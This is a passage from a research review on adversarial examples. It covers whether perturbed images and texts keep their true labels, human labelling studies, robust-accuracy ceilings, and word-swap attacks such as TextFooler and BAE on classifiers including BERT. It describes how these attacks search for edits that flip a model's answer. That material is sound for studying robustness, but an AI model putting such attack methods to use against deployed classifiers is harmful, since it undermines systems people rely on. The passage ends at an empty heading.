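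Jacobsen and colleagues give a geometric example in which one blind spot causes both kinds of error. The task is to say which of two spheres a point lies on, where the spheres share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. In an ordinary adversarial attack, the attacker moves a point around the outer sphere until so much of its length is in the ignored coordinates that the classifier places it on the inner sphere. An attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by adding length in the ignored coordinates, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. Someone who tested the inner sphere only with ordinary attacks would find no errors.

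Tramèr and colleagues explain that a model can miss label changes and still score well on a test set if it relies on features that predict the label in a tidy dataset but don't define it. In their simplified version, one feature is +½ or −½ and determines the true label. A second feature is +1 or −1 and nearly always matches the label in the dataset, but not in the wider world. A classifier that uses only the second feature keeps the same prediction under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.99, because no such change can flip that feature's sign. But a change of slightly more than ½ is enough to flip the first feature's sign, which changes the true label without changing the prediction.

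In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than one half is one such feature. It is fairly predictive of an 8 and remains so under ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, but nobody would define an 8 that way. The digits are also centred and upright, so the test set contains nothing like the altered digits, and relying on such features barely lowers the model's test accuracy.

### From digits to photographs

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models withstood sizeable attacks. They expect the same trade-off in photographs once models become more robust, because photographs often contain small objects, and removing one changes the label while moving the image only a small ℓ2 distance.

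The size of the object an attacker can erase depends on the limit. Suppose the attacker paints over an object with background, changing each colour value by about 0.3. Erasing k pixels then takes an ℓ2 distance of about 0.3 × √(3k). A distance of 19, as in the goldfinch example, is enough to erase a patch of about 37×37 pixels, while CIFAR-10's limit of 0.5 is enough for about one pixel. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 or 8/255 rules out this method because no colour value can change by more than about 0.03. The small-object argument is therefore strong against large ℓ2 limits but barely applies to the ℓ∞ limits that most papers use.

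To change a label within an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker has to alter textures and faint edges across the picture. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a change of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet limit, makes an image of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, another ImageNet class. People see nothing recognizable in random noise of the same size.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured how much such changes affect people. They ran three online studies, one for each norm, with 399 participants in all. Each participant picked one of ten labels for each of 25 images, all from one of three sets: unaltered images, images altered to fool a model, or images altered to fool both the model and people. Nobody saw two versions of the same image, so memory of the original could not influence the answers.

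For ℓ0, a team member edited MNIST digits by hand while checking the model's answer, changing about 35 pixels on average. For CIFAR-10, a program attacked the model while either raising or lowering the altered image's structural similarity (SSIM) to the original.

| Limit | Unaltered | Altered to fool the model | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0, 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
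| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Sharif and colleagues show that two changes of equal size can have very different effects on people. The kind of failure seems to differ between their two datasets. On the hand-edited digits, participants were confident in their wrong answers (4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for unaltered digits), so they probably saw a different digit. On the CIFAR-10 images, confidence fell from over 4 to about 3, which suggests that many pictures had become hard to recognise.

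The CIFAR-10 limits are also far larger than those used now. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual 8/255, and an ℓ2 limit of 6 is twelve times the leaderboard's. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people. Still, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, even the attack designed to keep the image similar lowered people's accuracy by 12 points.

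### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the usual limit of 8/255. They ran AutoAttack at that limit on their best model, which misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 altered test images, and three members of their team labeled those 2,629. The raters chose one of the ten classes for each image and marked their confidence as low or high, and later did the same for the unaltered originals. The researchers added GPT-4 as a fourth rater.

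An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule is lenient, because one confident rater can make an image valid even if the others see something else. The other 727 images were invalid. Of these, 39% were classed as deceptive, meaning that most raters made the same mistake as the model. One altered image of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. The remaining invalid images were classed as ambiguous because they showed no clear object.

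On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. Adding the 7,371 images that the model got right, and assuming people would get all of those right too, gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46%.

That assumption favors people. Nobody looked at the 7,371 images, which are the ones on which the model's answer didn't change, so any invariance-based adversarial examples would be among them. Bartoldson and colleagues add that the attack targeted the model, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed for them.

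Another problem works in the opposite direction. People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, which implies that they mislabelled roughly 11–15% of the originals. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and these were difficult for the model to classify. By my calculation, 3 to 4 points of the 9.5-point shortfall would have existed without any attack.

The judgments of three colleagues who know the purpose of a study are weak evidence for a number that could change how people interpret a leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this and put some of the images in a public quiz, but apparently nobody has repeated the study with outside raters. Other work makes the result plausible. In earlier experiments by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, for example, attacks on robust networks misled people more than attacks on ordinary ones.

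Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a similar effect at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. He attacked a defence he had helped design and showed two of the successful results to a lecture audience, with a short list of classes to choose from. Like the model, most of the audience took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain. This is an anecdote about two images, and Fort has an interest in excusing the defence's failures.

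The note makes a more solid point about an earlier attack that had reportedly broken the same defence within 8/255. Fort found that each of the attack's 20 rounds measured the limit from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. The attack's developers agreed that this was a mistake. Fort's example, at 83/255, is visibly distorted, so looking at a few images would probably have exposed the error.

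A small pilot in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) gives a rough idea of where human recognition starts to fail. The attack changes an image by *at least* a given ℓ2 size while keeping the model's answer the same. Five people labelled CIFAR-10 images altered this way, with "cannot tell" as an option.

| ℓ2 size of the change | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
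| People correct | 85% | 88% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| "Cannot tell" | 7% | 6% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |

The model gave the original label every time. Borji emphasises the right-hand side of the table, where the model confidently labels images that people can't recognise, and finds that adversarial training does nothing to prevent this. The left-hand side is more relevant to the usual limits. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.74, and people did as well at distances of 1 and 2.5 as on unaltered images. Each of these figures comes from fewer than 20 judgements, and the attack wasn't designed to create a different object. The results suggest that most changes of this size are harmless, but they don't rule out that an attack designed to find exceptions could do so for a few per cent of images.

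### The highest score a perfect model could get

Robust accuracy counts a changed answer as wrong even when the true label has changed too. If a permitted change can alter the true label of a share q of test images, a perfect model therefore scores 1 − q.

The result is only approximate when an altered image has no valid label, because even a perfect model must then give some answer, which might be the old label. With Bartoldson and colleagues' numbers, q is 727 out of 10,000, or 7.27%, which puts the ceiling at about 92.7%. If we count only the deceptive images, q is about 2.8% and the ceiling is 97.2%. An attack aimed at the perfect model would search directly for label changes and could find more of them, so the true ceiling may be lower.

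Invalid images account for about 28% of the best model's 2,629 recorded failures. The other 1,902 are images that at least some raters could still label correctly. The benchmark therefore understates how well the model does, but most of its failures are real.

When Bartoldson and colleagues remove the invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273). The corrected score is somewhat too high because the raters looked only at the model's failures. Removing invalid failures can only raise the score, while an image that no longer fits its original label still counts as a success if the model gave that label. The list of invalid images also comes from attacks on a single model, so it wouldn't be a neutral basis for ranking others. A fairer correction would have people label a random sample of altered images, regardless of the model's answers.

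### Robust models and people on ImageNet

Nobody seems to have done this for ImageNet at 4/255, but *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested whether models trained at that limit categorize images as people do. It used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust models confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion" and the other "race car", for example. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each model agreed with individual people about half the time (48.6–51.3%), while the other participants' majority answer matched a person's answer 85–87% of the time.

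The average agreement over all four models had to be about 50%, the headline result of "chance", because the two models being compared always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them matched any given response. Two other results are more informative. None of the four models matched people much more or less often than the others, and 17 other robust models, which weren't used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between two people. These pictures aren't small changes to photographs, so they don't show that 4/255 is too large. But the results suggest that training a model to keep its answer constant within the limit teaches it only part of what people mean by a category.

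People can also confirm that a large change leaves the label unchanged. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs from ten ImageNet classes under geometric masks that had fooled several models. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level, with 25 images per level, so the researchers could count the models' wrong answers as errors.

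### Training with better labels

If some altered images no longer match their original labels, adversarial training also uses wrong labels. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like a mix of horse and dog after the ten-step attack used in training.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that an attack can make a label less accurate before it changes which label is most likely. Suppose everyone calls an image a horse, and after the attack 90% still do while 10% say something else. "Horse" is still the best single label, but it now overstates how clear the image is. If we drew one person's answer at random for each such image, 10% of the answers would differ from the label used in training. The paper proves a lower bound on this effect, which grows with the attack's size as long as the attack is small. The bound guarantees nothing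 for images whose label everyone agreed on before the attack, as in this example.

Dong and colleagues use this to explain why robust accuracy on test images often falls late in training. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, it fell from a best of 47.35% to 41.42% at the end. When they replaced the old labels with a blend weighted mostly toward an earlier robust model's probabilities, it ended at 48.80%, close to its best of 49.05%. This fits their explanation, but softer labels can help training for other reasons, and no people labelled the images. The theory also assumes that a robust model's probabilities approximate the true ones, which the ImageNet results above give some reason to doubt.

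In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) made 500 label-changing MNIST digits with Tramèr and colleagues' program. They had ten people label the digits, then trained a small network on them, using the most common answer for each digit as its label. They tested the network on 100 handmade digits from Tramèr and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

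| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attack at 0.3 | Label-changing digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Against ordinary attacks | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Against ordinary attacks, then on label-changing digits | 99.0 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| Both at once | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

When Rauter and colleagues trained an ordinary network further on these digits, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9% with the program's own labels, compared with 95.0% with the human labels. Training on both kinds of example at once worked better than training on one after the other, though the scores fluctuated a good deal during training. They calculated that training on both at once is the best choice when label-changing digits make up between 43% and 90% of the attacks. The model trained only against ordinary attacks does better below that range, and the undefended model does better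 above it.

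## Are human labels stable enough to serve as ground truth?

Rauter and colleagues labelled each altered digit with the most common answer from ten people. This works if another ten people, or the same ten with more time or different options, would answer the same way. For most ordinary images they probably would. But people disagree about a sizeable minority of unaltered images, their answers depend on what researchers ask, and some alterations that are small by the usual measures can change what most people see.

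### Disagreement before any attack

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) collected about 51 human judgements for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Each of 2,571 Mechanical Turk workers chose one of the ten classes for 200 images, with no time limit. Most of the uncertainty was in about 30% of the images. These results probably overstate label uncertainty for photographs in general, since Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because people give more varied answers to tiny images than to sharp ones.

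One recommendation is to keep the whole distribution of people's answers instead of a single true label. If 60% of people call an image a cat and 40% call it a dog, the single label "cat" makes "dog" as wrong as "truck". Networks trained on the distributions did better on images from other collections than networks trained on single labels. Their loss under a one-step gradient attack was also roughly half as large, but accuracy under that attack rose for only five of eight networks, and accuracy under PGD was 1% instead of 0%. The distributions contain useful information about the images, but training on them is not much of a defence.

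ImageNet's builders searched the internet for pictures of a class, then asked workers whether each picture showed it. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) points out that workers can accept a wrong label when they aren't offered a better one. They accepted "quill" for a feather boa and "passenger car" for a school bus. Many pictures also contain several objects but have only one label, and a few classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same.

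Beyer and colleagues therefore collected new labels for the 50,000 validation images. They kept the old label wherever a group of models all predicted it, which left 24,889 images for people to check. Five raters saw up to eight candidate labels at once and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left the other 3,163 with none. The labels also depended on the raters' expertise. On 256 images that five computer-vision experts had labelled, a simple majority of the ordinary raters found only 72% of the experts' labels.

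Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the ImageNet validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They conclude that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images have more than one correct label, and 3.8% show nothing from any ImageNet class. They argue that nobody can realistically label a collection of this size in one pass, because annotators only discover errors and unclear definitions as they work.

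Robust accuracy on ImageNet is measured against these original labels. A model that always gave a correct answer would disagree with about 12% of them before any attack, and where a picture has several correct labels, it would have to guess which one the dataset's builders used. Beyer and colleagues calculate that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would score about 30% on "desktop computer", because those pictures usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two of the best models scored 71.1%, so they had evidently learned which object the builders' procedure tends to favour. Most of these problems come from a badly framed question and are not evidence that people waver about what a picture shows.

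### Do perturbations sway people?

Before 2018, researchers generally assumed that perturbations designed for networks had no effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, each with an extra layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. The ℓ∞ limit was 32/255, large enough to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a burst of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

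As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, which keeps its size but removes nearly all of its effect on networks. People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations did more than make the images harder to see.

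Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reanalysed this experiment and estimated the difference in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. They also gave about 50 other people unlimited time to tell the altered cats from the altered dogs, and these people still made more errors than with the control (13.5% against 8.9%). This suggests that perturbations of this size partly hide the features that distinguish the two animals.

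Veerabadran and colleagues then tried smaller changes, between 2/255 and 16/255, with no time limit. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People tended to pick the first when asked which looked more like a cat and the second when asked about a truck, so they can't simply have been choosing the more distorted picture. The effect was small, however. At 2/255, people's choices matched the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to create it.

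Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a far larger effect by changing the network that guides the attack. In their experiment, 119 Mechanical Turk workers saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal classes. Perturbations computed on a standard network barely affected the answers, even at an ℓ2 size of 30. Perturbations of the same size from an adversarially trained network moved about 90% of answers away from the original class. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference in follow-up experiments.

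| Experiment | Viewing time | Size of change | People | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief viewing, two options | 63–71 ms | ℓ∞ = 32/255 | 38 | 4–9 points more errors than with the control |
| Choice between two altered versions | Unlimited | ℓ∞ = 2/255 | 389 | 52% choose as predicted (chance 50%) |
| Nine options, standard network | 200 ms | ℓ2 = 30 | 119 in all | Little or none |
| Nine options, robust network | 200 ms | ℓ2 = 30 | 119 in all | 60% choose the target (chance 11%) |

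Gaziv and colleagues had expected people's labels to stay stable under changes of size 30, because random noise of that size does not disturb people and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But 30 is about five times the largest ℓ2 distance allowed by ImageNet's usual limit of 4/255. With the most effective network, the target class reached 10% of people's answers at a size of about 9, one and a half times what that limit allows. The experiment is strong evidence that a change can seem small when measured by distance and still alter the category people see, but it doesn't establish that this happens within the limits in use.

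Robust networks don't necessarily have the same categories as people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* notes that a partial overlap would be enough for perturbations to carry over. Its participants also rated their confidence in their answers about the computer-generated pictures. When a participant was certain, the majority answer among the others matched theirs about 93% of the time. This is encouraging for the use of human labels, since people agreed about strange pictures that had no original label to fall back on. However, they had only two options, which makes agreement easier.

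Researchers can also search for images that people label differently. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports an experiment in which 400 people said which number, from 0 to 9, they saw in images generated close to the boundaries between networks' categories. The researchers excluded 154 participants based on check trials, which left about six answers for each of 19,943 images. They used these answers to assemble a collection of digits that people disagreed about. Six answers can show that people disagree about an image, but they give only a rough estimate of how much.

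### Can people guess the machine's label?

Some adversarial images start from nothing recognisable, such as a colourful pattern that a network confidently labels "bagel". Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) tested whether people could work out such labels. Its eight experiments, mostly with about 200 people each, used patterns of this kind and altered digits, photographs and 3D objects. Given the network's label and a random alternative, 98% of participants chose the network's label more often than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% did better than chance, and 90% did when the question was simply "What is this?", with no mention of a machine.

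Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that these percentages give the share of people who agreed with the network but leave out how often each person agreed. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. By this method, 45% of people guessing at random would be counted as agreeing. The real participants matched the network on about 10% of the images, and none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of them. An average of 10% is well above the 2% expected from guessing, but much weaker than "88%" suggests.

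Dujmović and colleagues then varied the response options. Two groups of 100 people saw the same ten patterns and chose among four labels for each, the network's and three alternatives. One group got random alternatives. The other got alternatives chosen to share some obvious feature with the pattern, so a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano came with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The first group agreed with the network 49.8% of the time and the second 28.5%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

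The choice of answer options can make participants agree with the network even if none of them recognises the object. Suppose that a pattern's colour and shape fit 40 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, including the network's. A participant is shown the network's label and three others, and picks at random among those that fit. If the other three labels are chosen at random, usually none of them fits, and the participant agrees with the network about 94% of the time. If all three fit, agreement falls to 25% for the same image.

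The researchers chose the difficult labels by their own judgement, so the 28.5% estimate is no more neutral than the 49.8% one. Agreement also depends on which images are used. When Dujmović and colleagues replaced patterns that people considered good examples of a class with poor examples of it, agreement fell from well above chance to below chance, although the network was equally confident about both. For static-like images that they generated themselves, agreement was at chance overall and not reliably above chance for any single image.

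The two papers can largely be reconciled, because people and networks share some features, but those features are often too general for people to identify the object. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also suggests that perturbations can contain shapes that people recognise. Menn, Feng and colleagues averaged the perturbations that 270 networks produced for the same photograph and showed people only the result. People picked the photograph's original class from 20 options 80.7% of the time. Single perturbations look like noise, so these shapes are mostly hidden in the images that people normally see.

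Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* it. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. This difference is lost when a classifier or a participant has to choose from a fixed list of labels.

### Why a bias is not a changed label

In several of these experiments, participants could not give the answer they would naturally have chosen. Elsayed and colleagues offered only "cat" and "dog" as labels for an aeroplane. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment on altered digits, participants could choose any digit except the original. They matched the network's answer 16% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, but this is evidence about their second choice, since their first was probably still the original digit. Borji added a "cannot tell" button because a person who recognises nothing but has to choose one of ten classes will still be right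 about a tenth of the time.

People can pick the more cat-like of two versions of an omelette image while still seeing an omelette in both, so their choice doesn't show that the label changed. Veerabadran and colleagues tested for changed labels by having people classify altered images one at a time. Participants made relatively few errors, even at a perturbation of 16/255.

The 52% result at 2/255 also corresponds to a very weak influence. Suppose the perturbation decided the choice on a share s of trials and people guessed on the rest. Then

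s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.52,

so s = 4%. The result is statistically reliable because there were so many trials. If the experiment divided them evenly among the four sizes, each size had about 9,300 choices and a standard error of about half a percentage point. An experiment this large can detect a bias far too weak to change what people call the picture.

To show that a label has changed, researchers need to offer both the original class and the new one, and most people have to choose the new one. The nine-way choice that Gaziv and colleagues used comes much closer to this. However, their 60% is an average over many images and people, and it would be the same if everyone saw the new animal in 60% of the images or if 60% of people saw it in every image. Some images had answers from only two participants, which is too few to tell whether that image's label had changed. Participants also could not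 report that they saw no clear animal.

### What the camera recorded or what people see

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a horse until everyone who looks at it sees a dog. The true label is still "horse" if it depends on what was photographed, but it is now "dog" if it depends on what people see in the image.

The best argument for origin is that it allows people to be wrong. Elsayed and colleagues stress that an adversarial example is designed to cause a *mistake*, and they don't define a mistake as a departure from human judgement. If they did, whatever people said would be correct by definition, and nobody could make an adversarial example for people. They compare this to asking whether a number is prime. A hurried person may well get it wrong, and we would want a model to give the right answer rather than the person's.

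The best argument for labeling by appearance is that a classifier receives only the pixels. If the altered horse image had exactly the same pixel values as an ordinary photograph of a dog, labeling by origin would make one a horse and the other a dog, and no person or model could get both right. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They note that a perturbed image is probably no longer a photograph of any natural scene, so it is hard to say what its real class is.

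Whether to label a changed image by its origin or its appearance depends on the task. Origin suits tasks in which the image is evidence about something else, such as whether there is a pedestrian in the road or whose face was at the door. If an attacker alters a car's camera feed so that neither the software nor a person watching the feed can see the pedestrian, the pedestrian is still there. The corrupted-instance definition of Diochnos and colleagues fits such tasks. Appearance suits tasks about the picture itself, such as image search, describing pictures to blind people or removing violent images. A moderator has no reason to keep a gory picture online because it was made from a harmless one. Either label can suit handwriting. If an attacker changes a customer's 3 on a cheque to a 5, the bank wants to know what the customer wrote, but someone testing a digit reader may only care what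 is on the paper now.

The two answers also disagree about when people have been fooled:

| What happens | Label by origin | Label by appearance |
|---|---|---|
| People take a cat for a dog at a glance, but not on a longer look | Fooled | Fooled |
| People see the new animal however long they look | Fooled | Not fooled, because the label has changed |
| People pick the more cat-like of two altered omelettes | Not fooled | Not fooled |

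The verdicts in the first row agree because people with more time can correct people with less. Elsayed and colleagues rely on this when they treat the original image's label as correct, arguing that their perturbations were small enough that people without a time limit would still see the same object. They are therefore confident that they fooled their participants without changing the true class. This method fails when the perturbations also affect people without a time limit, and they accept that anyone who wants to fool such people will need a better source of truth than human judgment of the images.

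Gaziv and colleagues found that altered images still changed which animal people reported seeing when they viewed the images for 800 milliseconds, but they did not test unlimited viewing. They count every departure from the original class as an error and describe people's sensitivity as "bugs" in human vision. That is correct if the original image determines the label. But if the label depends on what the altered image looks like, and people with unlimited time also see the new animal, then the participants made no mistake, and a model that still gives the original class is wrong. Robust accuracy is scored against the original label, while Bartoldson and colleagues judged by appearance when they called some altered CIFAR-10 images invalid.

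## When does a changed text keep its meaning and its label?

Any edit to a text is visible, so an attack on text depends on the edit leaving the meaning and label unchanged. Most attacks replace words with supposed synonyms. Studies that asked people to judge the edited texts got widely varying results. For TextFooler, a popular attack, estimates of how often a review keeps its original label range from 41% to 92%.

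### How one word can reverse the answer

A slight edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, give the example of changing "the movie is great" to "the movie is awful". A classifier that labels the edited sentence "negative" is correct.

Attack programs tend to find such edits because they search for whatever changes the model's answer. If the model is reasonably good, changing the right answer is one of the easiest ways to do that. Some attacks also choose replacement words by methods that can select a word's opposite. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, often give "cheap" and "pricey" similar lists. The BAE attack uses a language model to find words that fit in a gap, and opposites often fit equally well. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection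 of 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers, shows BAE changing "rotten pulp" to "fresh pulp" in one negative film review and "never manages" to "still manages" in another.

Xu and colleagues trained a network to rewrite reviews so that a classifier would misjudge them. Two annotators checked a small sample from each version of the network. An early version kept the original sentiment in only 12% of cases. The researchers then trained the network to elicit a less confident wrong answer from the classifier, for example 60% instead of 100%, which raised the share to 46%. Adding word embeddings designed to separate words with opposite meanings raised it to 64%. For most of the remaining texts, the annotators couldn't tell what the reviewer thought.

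Whether an edit changes the label also depends on the task. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, gives an example from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in the second sentence therefore changes the correct label from "entailment" to "neutral", though the same swap in a film review would rarely affect the sentiment.

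An edit can also destroy meaning without changing the label. In one *TCAB* example, an attack changes "moron" to "moon" in the opening insult of an abusive comment. The opening no longer makes sense, but the comment is still abusive because it goes on to call its readers brainless fools. Edits that keep the meaning but change the label, as with "why" and "wherefore", are much rarer.

### Four constraints on an altered text

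Morris and colleagues define a successful attack as an edit that fools the model and meets whatever constraints the attacker's situation imposes. They adapted the action spaces of Gilmer and colleagues into four kinds of constraint:

- *Semantics.* The altered text must mean the same as the original.
- *Grammaticality.* The edit must not introduce grammatical errors. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs this, because the paper still has to read well.
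- *Overlap.* The two texts must share most of their characters. This suits an attacker who is willing to misspell words, and a computer can check it exactly.
- *Non-suspicion.* A reader must not suspect that anyone has altered the text. This depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

An edit can meet some of these constraints and break others. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" has a grammatical error but the same meaning as Shakespeare's line. None of the four constraints is about the label. Attackers usually hope to preserve the label by preserving the meaning.

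### One attack, two questions

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the model's answer. Starting with the most important, it looks up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and discards any that make the sentence too different from the original, as measured by a computed similarity score. If one of the remaining swaps changes the model's answer, TextFooler makes it. Otherwise, it makes the swap that most reduces the model's confidence in the right label and moves on to the next word. On single-sentence film reviews, TextFooler lowered the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model at the time, from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six.

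Jin and colleagues had two judges evaluate 100 film-review sentences and 100 entailment examples that TextFooler had altered. The judges rated each altered sentence as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average rating was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the entailment examples. The judges also labelled the sentences, and their labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92% of the review cases and 85% of the entailment cases. By these measures, TextFooler mostly preserved both the meaning and the label.

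Morris and colleagues objected to the word "similar" because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. They instead showed people both passages, with the differences highlighted, and asked how far they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning," from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). They proposed that an attack should average at least 4, so that people generally agree that the meaning is the same.

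Ten Mechanical Turk workers rated each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "Not sure". One of its examples turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". An older attack, which uses a genetic algorithm to find word swaps, averaged 2.70.

On the film-review sentences alone, TextFooler scored 3.37, or 59% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top, compared with 91% in the original evaluation. The wording of the question probably explains part of this gap, but the two studies also used different raters and scales, and the altered sentences came from attacks on different models. To isolate the effect of the wording, the same people would have to answer both questions about the same sentences. The raters also disagreed with each other, and on average only about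 five of the ten chose the most popular answer.

The attacks did poorly on the other constraints too. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Workers who saw a mixture of original and altered film-review sentences judged 57% of the altered ones and 19% of the originals to be computer-altered.

### Resetting the thresholds

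TextFooler tried to preserve meaning by rejecting swaps when the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two words or two sentences fell below a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Morris and colleagues asked whether people would accept the results if these thresholds were higher.

They first asked workers whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to choose a minimum word similarity of 0.9. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum as 0.7, while Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5. Keeping the word minimum at 0.9, they then generated new examples at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per threshold. They chose 0.98, where people on average agreed that the meaning was the same. They also had the grammar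 checker reject any swap that introduced an error.

The table compares the original attack with the adjusted one. Meaning is the average rating out of 5, and success is the percentage of attempts that changed BERT's answer.

| Dataset | Meaning, original | Meaning, adjusted | Success, original | Success, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
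| MR (film-review sentences) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI (entailment) | – | – | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MultiNLI (entailment) | – | – | 95.1 | 14.8 |

The attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset, and the Yelp examples were still just short of the required 4. The higher word threshold caused most of this drop. Without it, the adjusted attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of attempts, whereas removing the grammar check barely changed the success rate.

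Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. The evidence supports that for these attacks, but the fall of 70 to 90 points doesn't mean that people would have rejected all the lost examples. A threshold that works well on average can still discard harmless edits and keep doubtful ones. Among ten attempts the researchers picked at random, the adjusted attack could no longer change "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which seems a fair paraphrase. Its one success, changing a film's "clever bits" to "clever traits", seems a worse paraphrase. A failed search also doesn't prove that no acceptable edit exists, especially when the attack can only swap single words.

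The stricter test also changed which attack looked better. TextFooler had reported higher success rates than the genetic attack. With the same constraints on both, the genetic search did slightly better, at 12.0% against 10.6% under the adjusted constraints and 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's own. The apparent progress had come from looser limits on meaning. (The genetic search is far slower, needing at least 40 times as many queries to the model.)

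### How often the label survives

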